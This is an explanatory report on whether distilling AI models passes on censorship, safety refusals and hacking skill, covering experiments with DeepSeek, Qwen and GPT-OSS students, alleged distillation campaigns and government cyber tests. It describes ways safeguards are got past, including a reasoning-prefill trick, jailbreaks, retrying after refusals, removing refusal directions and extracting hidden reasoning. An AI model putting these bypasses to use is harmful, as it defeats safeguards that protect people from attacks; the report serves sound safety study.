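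The researchers always used 1,000 ordinary examples, so the experiment can't show whether the share or the number of censored answers matters. To have the same effect, the 800,000 samples used for R1's students would have needed about 8,000 censored answers on Taiwan if the share matters, while about ten might have been enough if the number does. The students' tiny censorship rates make anything like 8,000 very unlikely.

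Censorship of this kind is probably easy to learn because the added answers were all about one subject, used similar phrases and had an empty reasoning trace. The other 1,000 examples had real reasoning. Replacing the stock answers with one fixed refusal made the pattern even simpler, which may be why it worked best.

As the researchers added more censored answers about Taiwan to the training data, the student also censored more questions on other political subjects and more often skipped its reasoning on ordinary science questions. Naseh and colleagues say that the student's skills were largely unaffected. This is roughly right, but every student trained on censored answers scored lower on MATH-500 (80.0% to 82.8%) than the one trained without any (84.6%). All of them still scored above the starting model (77.0%).

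### CTGT's finance experiment

On July 29, 2026, CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models, published a test of whether DeepSeek's political refusals pass to a student when the training data has no political content. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the work on the forum Hacker News under the username cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the starting model for the student was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

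The student did not copy whole answers. Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a security company's account of the study, describes the method:

1. GPT-OSS tries to solve a finance problem, such as pricing an option.
2. If it gets the answer wrong, the researchers locate the first mistake in its reasoning and insert a short hint there, written by DeepSeek.
3. GPT-OSS continues from the hint.
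4. Training uses the reverse KL divergence to pull the student toward the corrected reasoning, over about the next 100 tokens.

To see what the training does without DeepSeek, CTGT trained a second, "self-distilled" student in the same way, but with hints that GPT-OSS wrote for itself.

To test for censorship, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair is about a sensitive Chinese subject and the other about a similar subject elsewhere. The Great Leap Forward, for example, is paired with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. This separates a model that avoids Chinese subjects from one that avoids grim subjects in general. Four AI judges from different companies scored how faithfully each answer dealt with the facts, from 0 to 100. The avoidance score $A$ is 100 minus the average of those scores, and the gap for $N$ pairs is

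$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(A_i^{\text{China}} - A_i^{\text{elsewhere}}\big)$$

The table gives the results for the core political questions.

| Model | Avoidance, Chinese subjects | Avoidance, other subjects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (starting model) | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| Self-distilled student | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
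| DeepSeek's student | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

The teacher's gap was about seven standard deviations from what chance would produce. CTGT ran DeepSeek's weights itself after an outside service blocked some of the prompts, so this gap comes from the model, not an external safeguard. The judges' scores correlated closely with 96 human scores (0.948).

DeepSeek's student didn't become more like its teacher. For example, Semafor, which had early access to the paper, reported that when asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek claimed there was no evidence of them, while the student said evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

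cgorlla says that every student stayed within one point of its starting model, but by the table's figures, DeepSeek's student moved 1.82 points. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because the student moved away from DeepSeek.

### Objections to the CTGT study

Several Hacker News readers thought the result was obvious, since the training data contained nothing about Chinese politics. Gorlla answered that CTGT had expected it too, but that the public argument over Chinese models needed data from a realistic task. Another commenter defended the design by pointing out that if the data had included political questions, the student could have copied the answers, and the experiment would not have tested for hidden transfer.

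But hidden transfer was unlikely here, because the teacher and student were unrelated models. The student also trained on just a few hundred examples, and DeepSeek contributed only hints to them. Gorlla accepts the point about unrelated models and says CTGT will next try a Chinese teacher with a Chinese starting model such as Qwen.

DeepSeek's student also did little better at finance than the self-distilled student. Over three training runs, they averaged 83.2% and 82.6% on a test of 238 questions, a difference of about one question. The student could apparently have learned as much about finance without DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's hints had so little effect on the skill they were meant to teach, it isn't surprising that they had no effect on the student's politics.

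One reader complained that the post's title generalizes about distillation from one narrow task. Gorlla replied that most companies distill models for narrow tasks and that CTGT had been open that this was a low-risk case. The study is reassuring for a bank that wants help with option pricing, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a developer trains a model on hundreds of thousands of DeepSeek's answers to all kinds of questions.

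Outsiders can't fully repeat CTGT's work. According to Penligent, CTGT released its prompts, the models' answers, the judges' scores and its code, but not the three trained adapters (small sets of added weights) used in the main comparison. Anyone can regrade the published answers, but they can ask only a few new questions, through an online demo.

CTGT also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells distilled models, and Gorlla told Semafor that banks and other regulated firms hesitate to use models based on Chinese ones, partly because they fear inherited censorship. The models CTGT sells don't use Chinese models, which makes the conflict of interest milder. The study covers only one pair of models, and an independent team should repeat it with others.

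### A student that picked up a pro-Beijing slant

The best evidence against a general rule that censorship doesn't transfer comes from a different Chinese teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) had Qwen answer 20,000 prompts from a general-purpose training set, then trained Meta's raw Llama-3.2-3B on the answers. The test had 90 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, and a judge model counted the documented facts each model actively denied.

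Qwen denied about 44% of the facts. Llama denied about 1% before distillation and about 35% after. Conmy had already used another model to remove everything related to China from the 20,000 examples, but it found only 4.

The raw Llama's 1% starting denial rate may be misleadingly low, since the model has had no chat training and may deny few facts because it gives few proper answers. In a second experiment, which shows the teacher's influence more clearly, Conmy added 660 prompts about China, about 3% of the enlarged dataset. When Qwen answered them, the student's denial rate rose to 48%. Deleting bad answers had not worked, but when Google's more honest Gemma 3 answered the same prompts, the rate fell to about 5%.

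The different starting models probably explain much of why Conmy's student changed and CTGT's didn't. GPT-OSS already had its own way of answering political questions, and nothing in the few hundred finance examples trained it to answer them differently. The raw Llama wasn't yet an assistant, and it learned to be one from 20,000 of Qwen's complete answers. Conmy also suggests that answers about politics in general may have carried the slant, in which case it wasn't very hidden.

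Conmy chose Llama because the raw version of Qwen3.5-9B already censored a good deal before distillation. This will complicate CTGT's planned test on a Qwen model, because any censorship in the student could have come from Qwen itself instead of the teacher.

### From political answers to safety refusals

A model may need different kinds of data to learn a political slant than to learn a refusal. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained an unfinished version of the open model OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples and looked at seven behaviors that emerged, including giving answers friendly to the Chinese government and refusing harmful requests. They then removed the examples that seemed most responsible for each behavior and retrained the model.

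For most of the behaviors, this worked no better than removing examples at random, but removing the relevant examples did reduce refusals. Training on coding problems alone still produced China-friendly answers but no increase in refusals, and refusals returned when the researchers added the relevant examples back. Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo had picked up most of the other behaviors earlier, as part of a general assistant character that almost any chat training brings out, but had to be taught to refuse. That fits the results with R1's students and suggests that a student needs to see refusals to learn them.

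The finding that 1% is enough may not carry over to refusals of harmful requests. Ten examples taught a student to avoid one subject, which it could recognize from the word "Taiwan". Harmful requests cover many subjects, and the same words can appear in a harmless question, so a student must learn to tell the two apart as well as learn a stock reply. R1's political censorship is also shallow, and a safety refusal that was as easy to bypass would be of little use. When Naseh and colleagues made R1 begin its reasoning trace with "Okay, the user is asking", repeating the phrase if necessary, it answered 97.86% of the questions it had censored.

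CTGT's result also isn't evidence that a student keeps the safety refusals it started with. CTGT didn't test harmful requests. Its test also couldn't have detected the kind of damage that harmless data did to refusals in Budathoki and colleagues' students, because GPT-OSS had no political censorship to lose.

CTGT didn't remove censorship from any model, since DeepSeek's remained in place and GPT-OSS never had it. Its work therefore doesn't support the Semafor article's argument that if censorship is so easy to strip away, other guardrails must be too. R1-1776, a version of R1 that the company Perplexity retrained on 40,000 prompts about censored subjects, is a better example of removing guardrails. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in its answers to their 10,030 questions, but two AI judges rated those answers factually accurate less often than the original R1's answers after jailbreaking.

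## Chinese models said to have been distilled from American ones

The political experiments used Chinese models as the teachers. American companies and agencies accuse DeepSeek and five other Chinese developers of doing the reverse, training their own models on the outputs of Claude, GPT and other American models without permission.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, say that such distilled models lack their teachers' safeguards, but neither reports testing one. Government institutes have tested several of the accused companies' models and found that they readily help with hacking tasks. American models evidently do the same tasks when their external safeguards are off, so these results don't show that distillation removed any refusals.

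### The claim about lost safeguards

The best-known version of the claim is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic says that American developers build systems to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". Two sentences earlier, it says more firmly that these models "lack necessary safeguards".

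The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) came out on the same day in February. In most of the brief, the Forum says only that people can copy a model's abilities without necessarily copying its safety measures. On coding it goes further, saying that distilled models can still code well but have picked up "little, if any, of the safety training" their teachers had.

Anthropic and the Forum are making different claims. Anthropic's "systems" may include filters and account checks, which a student can't retain because they were never in the teacher's weights. If Anthropic means only these, its claim is true of every student, including the small models that American companies distill from their own large ones. The Forum is talking about safety training, which does shape the weights, so its claim could be false and could be tested.

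OpenAI and the US government describe other dangers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, opens with the risk that stolen reasoning could reveal information withheld from a model's answers and help others reproduce its capabilities. The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. Its summary is about lost technological leadership and the time and money that Chinese companies save. The only safeguards the summary mentions are those the companies allegedly evade to access American models, and it cites no test of a student's refusals.

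### What the campaigns collected

Anthropic accuses three companies of copying Claude through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says it traced the exchanges to the companies using IP addresses, request metadata and similar evidence.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, evasive answers to political questions |
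| Moonshot (Kimi models) | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model in the meantime, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

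The best argument for the Forum's claim is that these companies weren't trying to copy refusals of harmful requests. The experiments with harmless data give little reason to expect a student model to pick up Claude's refusals from Claude's solutions to programming problems.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. So a developer that wants a certain kind of refusal can have a teacher model write examples of it, even if the teacher doesn't refuse those questions itself.

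OpenAI's case was about reasoning traces, which the company hides from users. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation, then asked the model in another to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI shut the operation down. The company blamed a "core cluster" of the activity on people working for Moonshot, but published no evidence and told Johnson it was withholding details for security reasons.

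Training on stolen reasoning traces could in principle pass on some safety behavior, since small models often became safer when they trained on traces written for deliberative alignment. But only traces from requests that the teacher considered refusing would do this, and someone who wants math and coding ability has no reason to send many such requests.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse three more companies, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and say the six companies together extracted billions of tokens. They say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. Z.ai had allegedly distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

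At least one of the agencies' lists can't be right as written. It names the American models that they say DeepSeek copied "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after that period had ended. Some of the data may have gone into later updates of R1 and V3, but the agencies don't say so there.

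### How the accused companies replied

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, said that Moonshot drew on Fable for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, and built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so the accusation would mean that Moonshot had researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days, which would be a world record. The exchange appears in a short Chinese news item, 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

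If Xia's dates are right, Moonshot can't have built K3 from scratch on Fable's outputs. It could still have used some of them in a final round of fine-tuning, which takes far less time than training a large model from the beginning.

Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, also denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models. In an interview reported by 李 (2026) in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, he credited the model's gains to original changes in its architecture, including a new mechanism for handling long texts. His denial doesn't rule out that the training data included some American outputs. The same article reports that Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist who publicly attacked K3, had conceded that distillation couldn't account for its performance.

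Outside researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). China rejected the accusation too and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

In an earlier disclosure, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek said that some of the web pages it collected contain many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its base model may have learned from them indirectly. It also said it had not intentionally included OpenAI's synthetic data in the last phase of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns language from huge amounts of text. The quoted statement doesn't cover fine-tuning, where copied answers would affect refusals most directly.

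### Hacking ability and refusals in government tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have tested models from three of the six accused companies. They measured hacking ability in several ways:

- CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system.
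- ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets a vulnerable copy and the patch that fixes it, and builds the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code it likes.
- "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

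The results below come from five publications: NIST's September 2025 announcement, CAISI (2026) on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

| Model | Hacking ability | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 and V3.1 | Best US model solved over 20% more cyber tasks than V3.1 | R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak; US models answered 8% |
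| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive-Diamond: 32%, against 71% for GPT-5.5 | Occasional refusals, which AISI got past by asking again |
| GLM-5.2 | CTF-Archive-Diamond: 39%; ExploitBench: 21%, against 41% for GPT-5.5 | Refused most of 30 openly malicious requests; refused none of 10 exploit tasks |
| Kimi K3 | ExploitBench: 32% | Safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits or attacking the simulated network |

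GLM-5.2 is the most informative case, because CAISI tested its refusals in two ways. In the first test, CAISI made 30 requests for help with tasks such as sabotage and evading security software, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. In the second test, CAISI asked it to build working attacks on V8 but stated no malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 did not refuse in any of the ten tasks, each of which could run to 300 messages.

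Both tests are small. If a model fully complied with 3 of 30 requests, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 26%. Ten tasks without a refusal are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 28%. Even so, GLM-5.2's refusals came from its weights, since CAISI ran the model on CAISI's own servers with no filter around it. If GLM-5.2 is distilled, as the agencies' advisory implies, a distilled model can refuse openly malicious requests. It may have learned to do so from Z.ai's safety training rather than from an American teacher.

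Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2. On average, it got to step 17 of "The Last Ones", while GLM-5.2 got to step 11 and the strongest American models to step 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it initial access, although the simulated network had no active defenders. On ExploitBench, K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it in 20 on average.

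AISI describes its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". V4 Pro sometimes refused, mainly when asked to work out how a compiled program operates, but it answered after a few more attempts. Retrying costs an attacker very little, since a full run at the network attack cost an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. On AISI's shorter tasks, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, and GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier.

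### What American models do without their filters

Judging by CAISI's description of its setup, the exploit-task results do not prove that the Chinese models lost refusals that their American teachers have.

CAISI measured hacking ability using versions of the American models without "system-level safeguards", which are external protections such as classifiers that block cyberattack requests. These versions kept the refusals trained into their weights. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. A model that refused most of the tasks could hardly score that well, so the weights of the American models must also allow a great deal of exploit development. GLM-5.2 did the same kind of work less skillfully, scoring 21.4%.

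A student model that had copied GPT-5.5's refusals perfectly would therefore probably help with most of these tasks too, so GLM-5.2's compliance isn't evidence that refusals were lost in distillation. The same is true of Kimi K3's, because UK AISI and CAISI again turned off the American models' external safeguards to measure the models' capabilities.

For the refusal tests, however, CAISI left the American models' external safeguards on and gave the Chinese models none, to match what the public can use. This is a sensible way to find out which model would be more useful to a criminal, but it gives weaker evidence about inheritance, because a refusal from GPT-5.5 may come from its weights or from a filter.

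Filters may also explain part of the gap NIST found between R1-0528 (94%) and the American models (8%), since three of the four American models it tested are available only through their developers' services. That part could be large, because DeepSeek's own filter stopped nearly all of R1's unsafe answers under jailbreaks.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without filters. The agencies accuse all three developers of copying Claude and GPT models. GLM-5.2 appeared more robust than the others against jailbreaks and hijacking. It also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, though many more than the American ones. If copying determined how often a student model refuses, the three should have refused at more similar rates. The differences could come from how much each company copied, but differences in their own safety training are at least as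 likely a cause.

The origin of a model's refusals matters less to someone who downloads the weights. CAISI and AISI both point out that users can remove the refusals, for instance by editing out the refusal direction. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

### What the tests can't separate

Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their training data came from American models, and the published counts are hard to interpret. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges with Claude held 2,000 tokens, they would total 6.8 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the 20 trillion training tokens Huang talks about. But fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, and DeepSeek needed only 800,000 samples to distill R1 into its six students. Moonshot's exchanges could have been a large part of its fine-tuning data, or it could have discarded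 most of them.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a weaker basis for any claim about its models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that they would have had a negligible effect on V4, and that a small team probably ran them without most of the company knowing. It describes Moonshot's and MiniMax's use of Claude as much broader.

The developers may also not have used the exchanges to imitate Claude's answers. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum describe several uses, which would affect refusals in different ways:

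- **Copying answers.** This is response-based distillation, which can teach refusals if the prompts include requests that the teacher refuses.
- **Writing tasks.** The teacher invents problems, and the student learns by reinforcement learning from its own attempts at them. The teacher's refusals have almost no way to reach it.
- **Grading.** The teacher scores the student's answers, as Claude did for DeepSeek. The student may then pick up the teacher's standards, including its view of what is harmful, but only on the subjects it is graded on.
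- **Fooling a discriminator.** Another model learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student trains until it can't. On a harmful prompt, a student that complied where the teacher refused would be easy to spot, so this method could teach refusals very effectively. On programming problems it would teach none.

Testers see only the finished model, so they can't separate the effects of distillation from those of the company's own safety work. After distillation, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek can each choose whether to train the model to refuse requests. Moonshot went further in October 2026 and reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro itself, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

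The teachers' answers may also have been altered. Anthropic is developing safeguards that make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI advise companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. Such answers would differ somewhat from those the public gets, and nobody has published how training on them affects a student's refusals.

Even a model that has only been pretrained may have learned refusals from another model. If the web pages DeepSeek trained on contained many answers by OpenAI's models, some of those answers were probably refusals, and DeepSeek's model could have picked them up before any deliberate distillation.

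### A comparison that would isolate distillation

The missing evidence is a student that differs from the accused one only in its teacher. Moonshot, for example, could take Kimi as it was before any of Claude's answers went in and make two copies. One would train on Claude's answers, and the other on answers to the same prompts from a different source, such as an earlier Kimi. Moonshot would then test both before adding any safety training of its own, with no filter around them. Let $A_0$ be the attack success rate of the starting model, $A_{\text{Claude}}$ the rate of the student that learned from Claude, and $A_{\text{control}}$ the rate of the other student. The change in the first student splits into two parts:

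$$A_{\text{Claude}} - A_0 = \big(A_{\text{Claude}} - A_{\text{control}}\big) + \big(A_{\text{control}} - A_0\big)$$

The first bracket is the effect of having Claude as the teacher instead of the other source. The second is the effect of further training on those prompts, which often weakens refusals no matter who wrote the answers. The government tests compare a finished Chinese model with a finished American one. They don't measure $A_0$ or $A_{\text{control}}$, so they can't isolate either effect.

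If the first bracket were close to zero, the student would have learned no more safety from Claude than from the other source, which is roughly what the Forum claims. If it were clearly negative, the student would have learned some of Claude's refusals. Moonshot could repeat the experiment with harmful requests added to the prompts, to see whether the students had failed to learn Claude's refusals or had never seen any. Working out how much of Claude's safety the students learned would also require Claude's own rate with its external safeguards off, which only Anthropic and testers with special access can measure.

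Outsiders can't run this experiment on Kimi's real training data, but they could run a smaller version with an open-weight American teacher. Testers can query such a model without going through a filter, and the Forum counts distillation from a permissively licensed open model as authorized. The agencies name one such model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, among those that Moonshot distilled. A researcher could train a raw model on GPT-oss-20b's answers to coding problems, train a control student on answers from a copy of GPT-oss-20b with its refusals suppressed, and publish the refusal rates of all the models involved.

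## Hacking skill in distilled models

Government testers found that several Chinese models hack well, but couldn't tell where the models had learned it. Smaller experiments with known teachers can show where the skill came from. In 2025 and 2026, researchers trained open-weight models on stronger models' records of solving security exercises, and the students became clearly better at the exercises. The two main studies from 2025 measured only skill, so they don't show whether their students also became more permissive.

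### Students trained on solved exercises

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a player proves that an attack worked by submitting a hidden string called the flag. A program can check the flag, so it is easy to sort successful attempts from failed ones.

In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 attempt thousands of these challenges and kept records of the attempts that found the flag. A second copy of V3 simulated the computer's responses, so the model never touched a real system. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on 9,464 of the records. In a follow-up, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), they ran 658 challenges on real software in isolated environments. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder solved 274 of them, which produced 486 records for training.

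Both studies tested the same three Qwen3 models on the same 323 challenges from high-school, university and professional competitions. The table shows the share of challenges each model solved.

| Student | Starting model | After 9,464 Cyber-Zero records | After 486 CTF-Dojo records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 23.2% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

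The largest model solved 71 challenges before training, 108 after training on the Cyber-Zero records and 103 after training on the CTF-Dojo records. Gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the challenges it solved were still high-school challenges. On the university challenges, training on the Cyber-Zero records raised its score from 4.7% to only 13.5%.

DeepSeek-V3 solved 30.3% of the test challenges and Qwen3-Coder 24.5%, so the 32-billion-parameter student did at least as well as its much larger teachers. One reason is that it learned only from their successes. Another is that in both studies the teachers received hints based on solutions that human players had published. Zhuo and colleagues found that V3 struggled to capture flags in the simulated challenges without the hints. Some of the skill in the records therefore came from people, and the teachers' own scores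 don't limit how well the students can do.

Training on ordinary programming didn't have the same effect. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen2.5 model trained to fix software bugs, solved 12.7% of the challenges, compared with 23.2% for a Qwen2.5 chat model of the same size. After training on the Cyber-Zero records, it solved 26.3%. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that debugging skills don't carry over to security. But the 7-billion-parameter version solved no challenges before the Cyber-Zero training because it failed to follow instructions, so some of the gap may come from overly narrow training rather than a lack of relevant skill.

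### How much the teacher contributes

A student might improve just from practicing the task, whoever wrote the examples. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) provide a useful comparison in *CyberForge*, although they tested a defensive skill, repairing security flaws. They planted 1,034 flaws in 80 real software projects and collected records of successful attempts by two teachers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemma 4 31B. The students were Gemma 4 31B itself and two smaller Gemmas.

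SEC-bench has 150 flaws in code written in C and C++, languages that also appear in the training data. PatchEval uses Python, JavaScript and Go. The table gives the share of flaws repaired.

| Student | Test | Starting model | Gemma 4 31B as teacher | GPT-5.4-mini as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | SEC-bench | 6.0% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | SEC-bench | 8.7% | 16.0% | 16.7% |
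| Gemma 4 31B | SEC-bench | 58.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | PatchEval | 2.6% | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | PatchEval | 3.9% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | PatchEval | 12.2% | 12.4% | 14.8% |

On SEC-bench, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma gained 6.7 points by training on its own successful repairs and 14.7 points by training on GPT-5.4-mini's. So nearly half of the larger gain may not have required a stronger teacher. For the two smaller students, the choice of teacher made almost no difference on this test. The teacher mattered much more on PatchEval, where GPT-5.4-mini's students did better at all three sizes.

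GPT-5.4-mini scored 74.0% on SEC-bench and 13.0% on PatchEval, so its largest student nearly matched it on the first test and outscored it on the second. Repairing a flaw and attacking it both require understanding the flaw, but these scores don't measure how much better the students became at attacking.

### Why the training data contain no refusals

In all three studies, the researchers kept only records of the teacher's successful attempts. This removed every refusal from the training data, because a refusal never captures a flag or repairs a program.

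Suppose a teacher attempts $N$ tasks, refuses a share $r$ of them, and succeeds at a share $s$ of the rest. The number of usable records is

$$K = N(1-r)s$$

and none of them is a refusal, however large $r$ is. With 10,000 tasks and a success rate of 20%, a teacher that refuses 10% of the time produces 1,800 records. One that refuses 90% of the time produces 200. A student of either teacher sees only compliance.

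The stricter teacher passes on less skill because its student has fewer records to learn from. When Zhuo and colleagues increased the number of CTF-Dojo records from zero to 486, the largest student's score rose almost linearly. A teacher's refusals can therefore make its student worse at hacking without making the student more likely to refuse. A developer can make up for the missing records by giving the teacher more tasks or switching to another teacher.

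Keeping only the attempts that find the flag would also remove the few refusals of security challenges that might otherwise end up in the training data. Even a few could matter, because ten censored answers were enough to teach Naseh and colleagues' student model to avoid questions about Taiwan.

A teacher's overall refusal rate is also a poor predictor of how it responds to hacking tasks. *CyberFactory* (2026) used GLM-5.2 as the teacher for OpenAegis, a model trained to detect and repair security flaws. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but no exploit-building tasks. The training data for a student that learned from GLM-5.2's successful security work would include examples of compliance but no refusals.

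Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 36.2% of the CTF-Dojo challenges without hints, more than either of the teachers that Zhuo and colleagues used. They left Anthropic's and OpenAI's models out of the training because of restrictions on distillation. Complying with a security exercise isn't a safety failure in itself, and refusing to help with a student's homework from a security course would be over-refusal. But a model trained only on exercises gets no examples of its teacher refusing when the target is a real company, so its training doesn't show which requests the teacher would refuse.

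On-policy distillation doesn't have to select successful attempts, because the student can learn from the teacher's probabilities on failed ones too. *CT0* (2026) used this method on security tasks, with a student of about 4 billion parameters and a larger open model as its teacher. If a teacher tended to refuse such tasks, it would give a high probability to words such as "Sorry", and the student would learn to do the same. A developer who wanted a capable hacking model would presumably notice this and choose a teacher that refused less often.

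### What happens to the student's own refusals

The Qwen3 students could already refuse some requests before they trained on any exercises. The records of successful break-ins taught them no new refusals, but could have weakened the ones they had. Qi and colleagues found that training on even harmless instructions can weaken a model's refusals, and these records are closer to harmful requests than most training data is.

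The damage to refusals could also be small. The exercises involve no victim, and a model might learn to solve them while still refusing to attack a hospital. Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo both warn that attackers could use the same skills, but their main experiments count only captured flags, so they can't show whether the models would refuse harmful requests.

The missing test would take little work because the starting models are public. A researcher could send Qwen3-32B openly malicious hacking requests before and after training it on the 486 records, as Zhou and colleagues did with cyberattack prompts for the R1-distilled Llama and its starting model. A control student would train on the same number of records of ordinary software repair. If both students became equally permissive, the hacking content would not be the cause.

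The researcher would also have to separate willingness from ability. Suppose the starting model agrees to write an exploit in 20 of 100 cases and succeeds in 2, while the student agrees in the same 20 cases and succeeds in 10. A judge that counts working exploits would report a fivefold increase in harm, though the student's refusals hadn't changed. Someone worried about attacks would care most about that increase, but retraining the student to refuse would target a behavior that distillation hadn't weakened.

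### Moonshot's decision to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro

A teacher's refusals could also explain why a distilled model lacks a skill. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits, but it was worse at this than the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. For example, filters on Claude could block requests for exploits, leaving a model trained on its answers with many examples of programming but few of hacking. This is a guess, since K3 may have been weaker for many other reasons.

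Whatever the cause, the weakness didn't last. In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Kimi announcement describes as K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
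|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

These tasks are much more realistic than capture-the-flag challenges. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), they involve recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. A model gets three attempts to run its own code on the target.

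Moonshot noticed that hacking ability kept rising as it scaled up post-training, and traced the rise to security material in the general training text and the reinforcement learning tasks. Maier says that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. The company may not have intended it, but practicing security tasks in reinforcement learning still trains a model in security.

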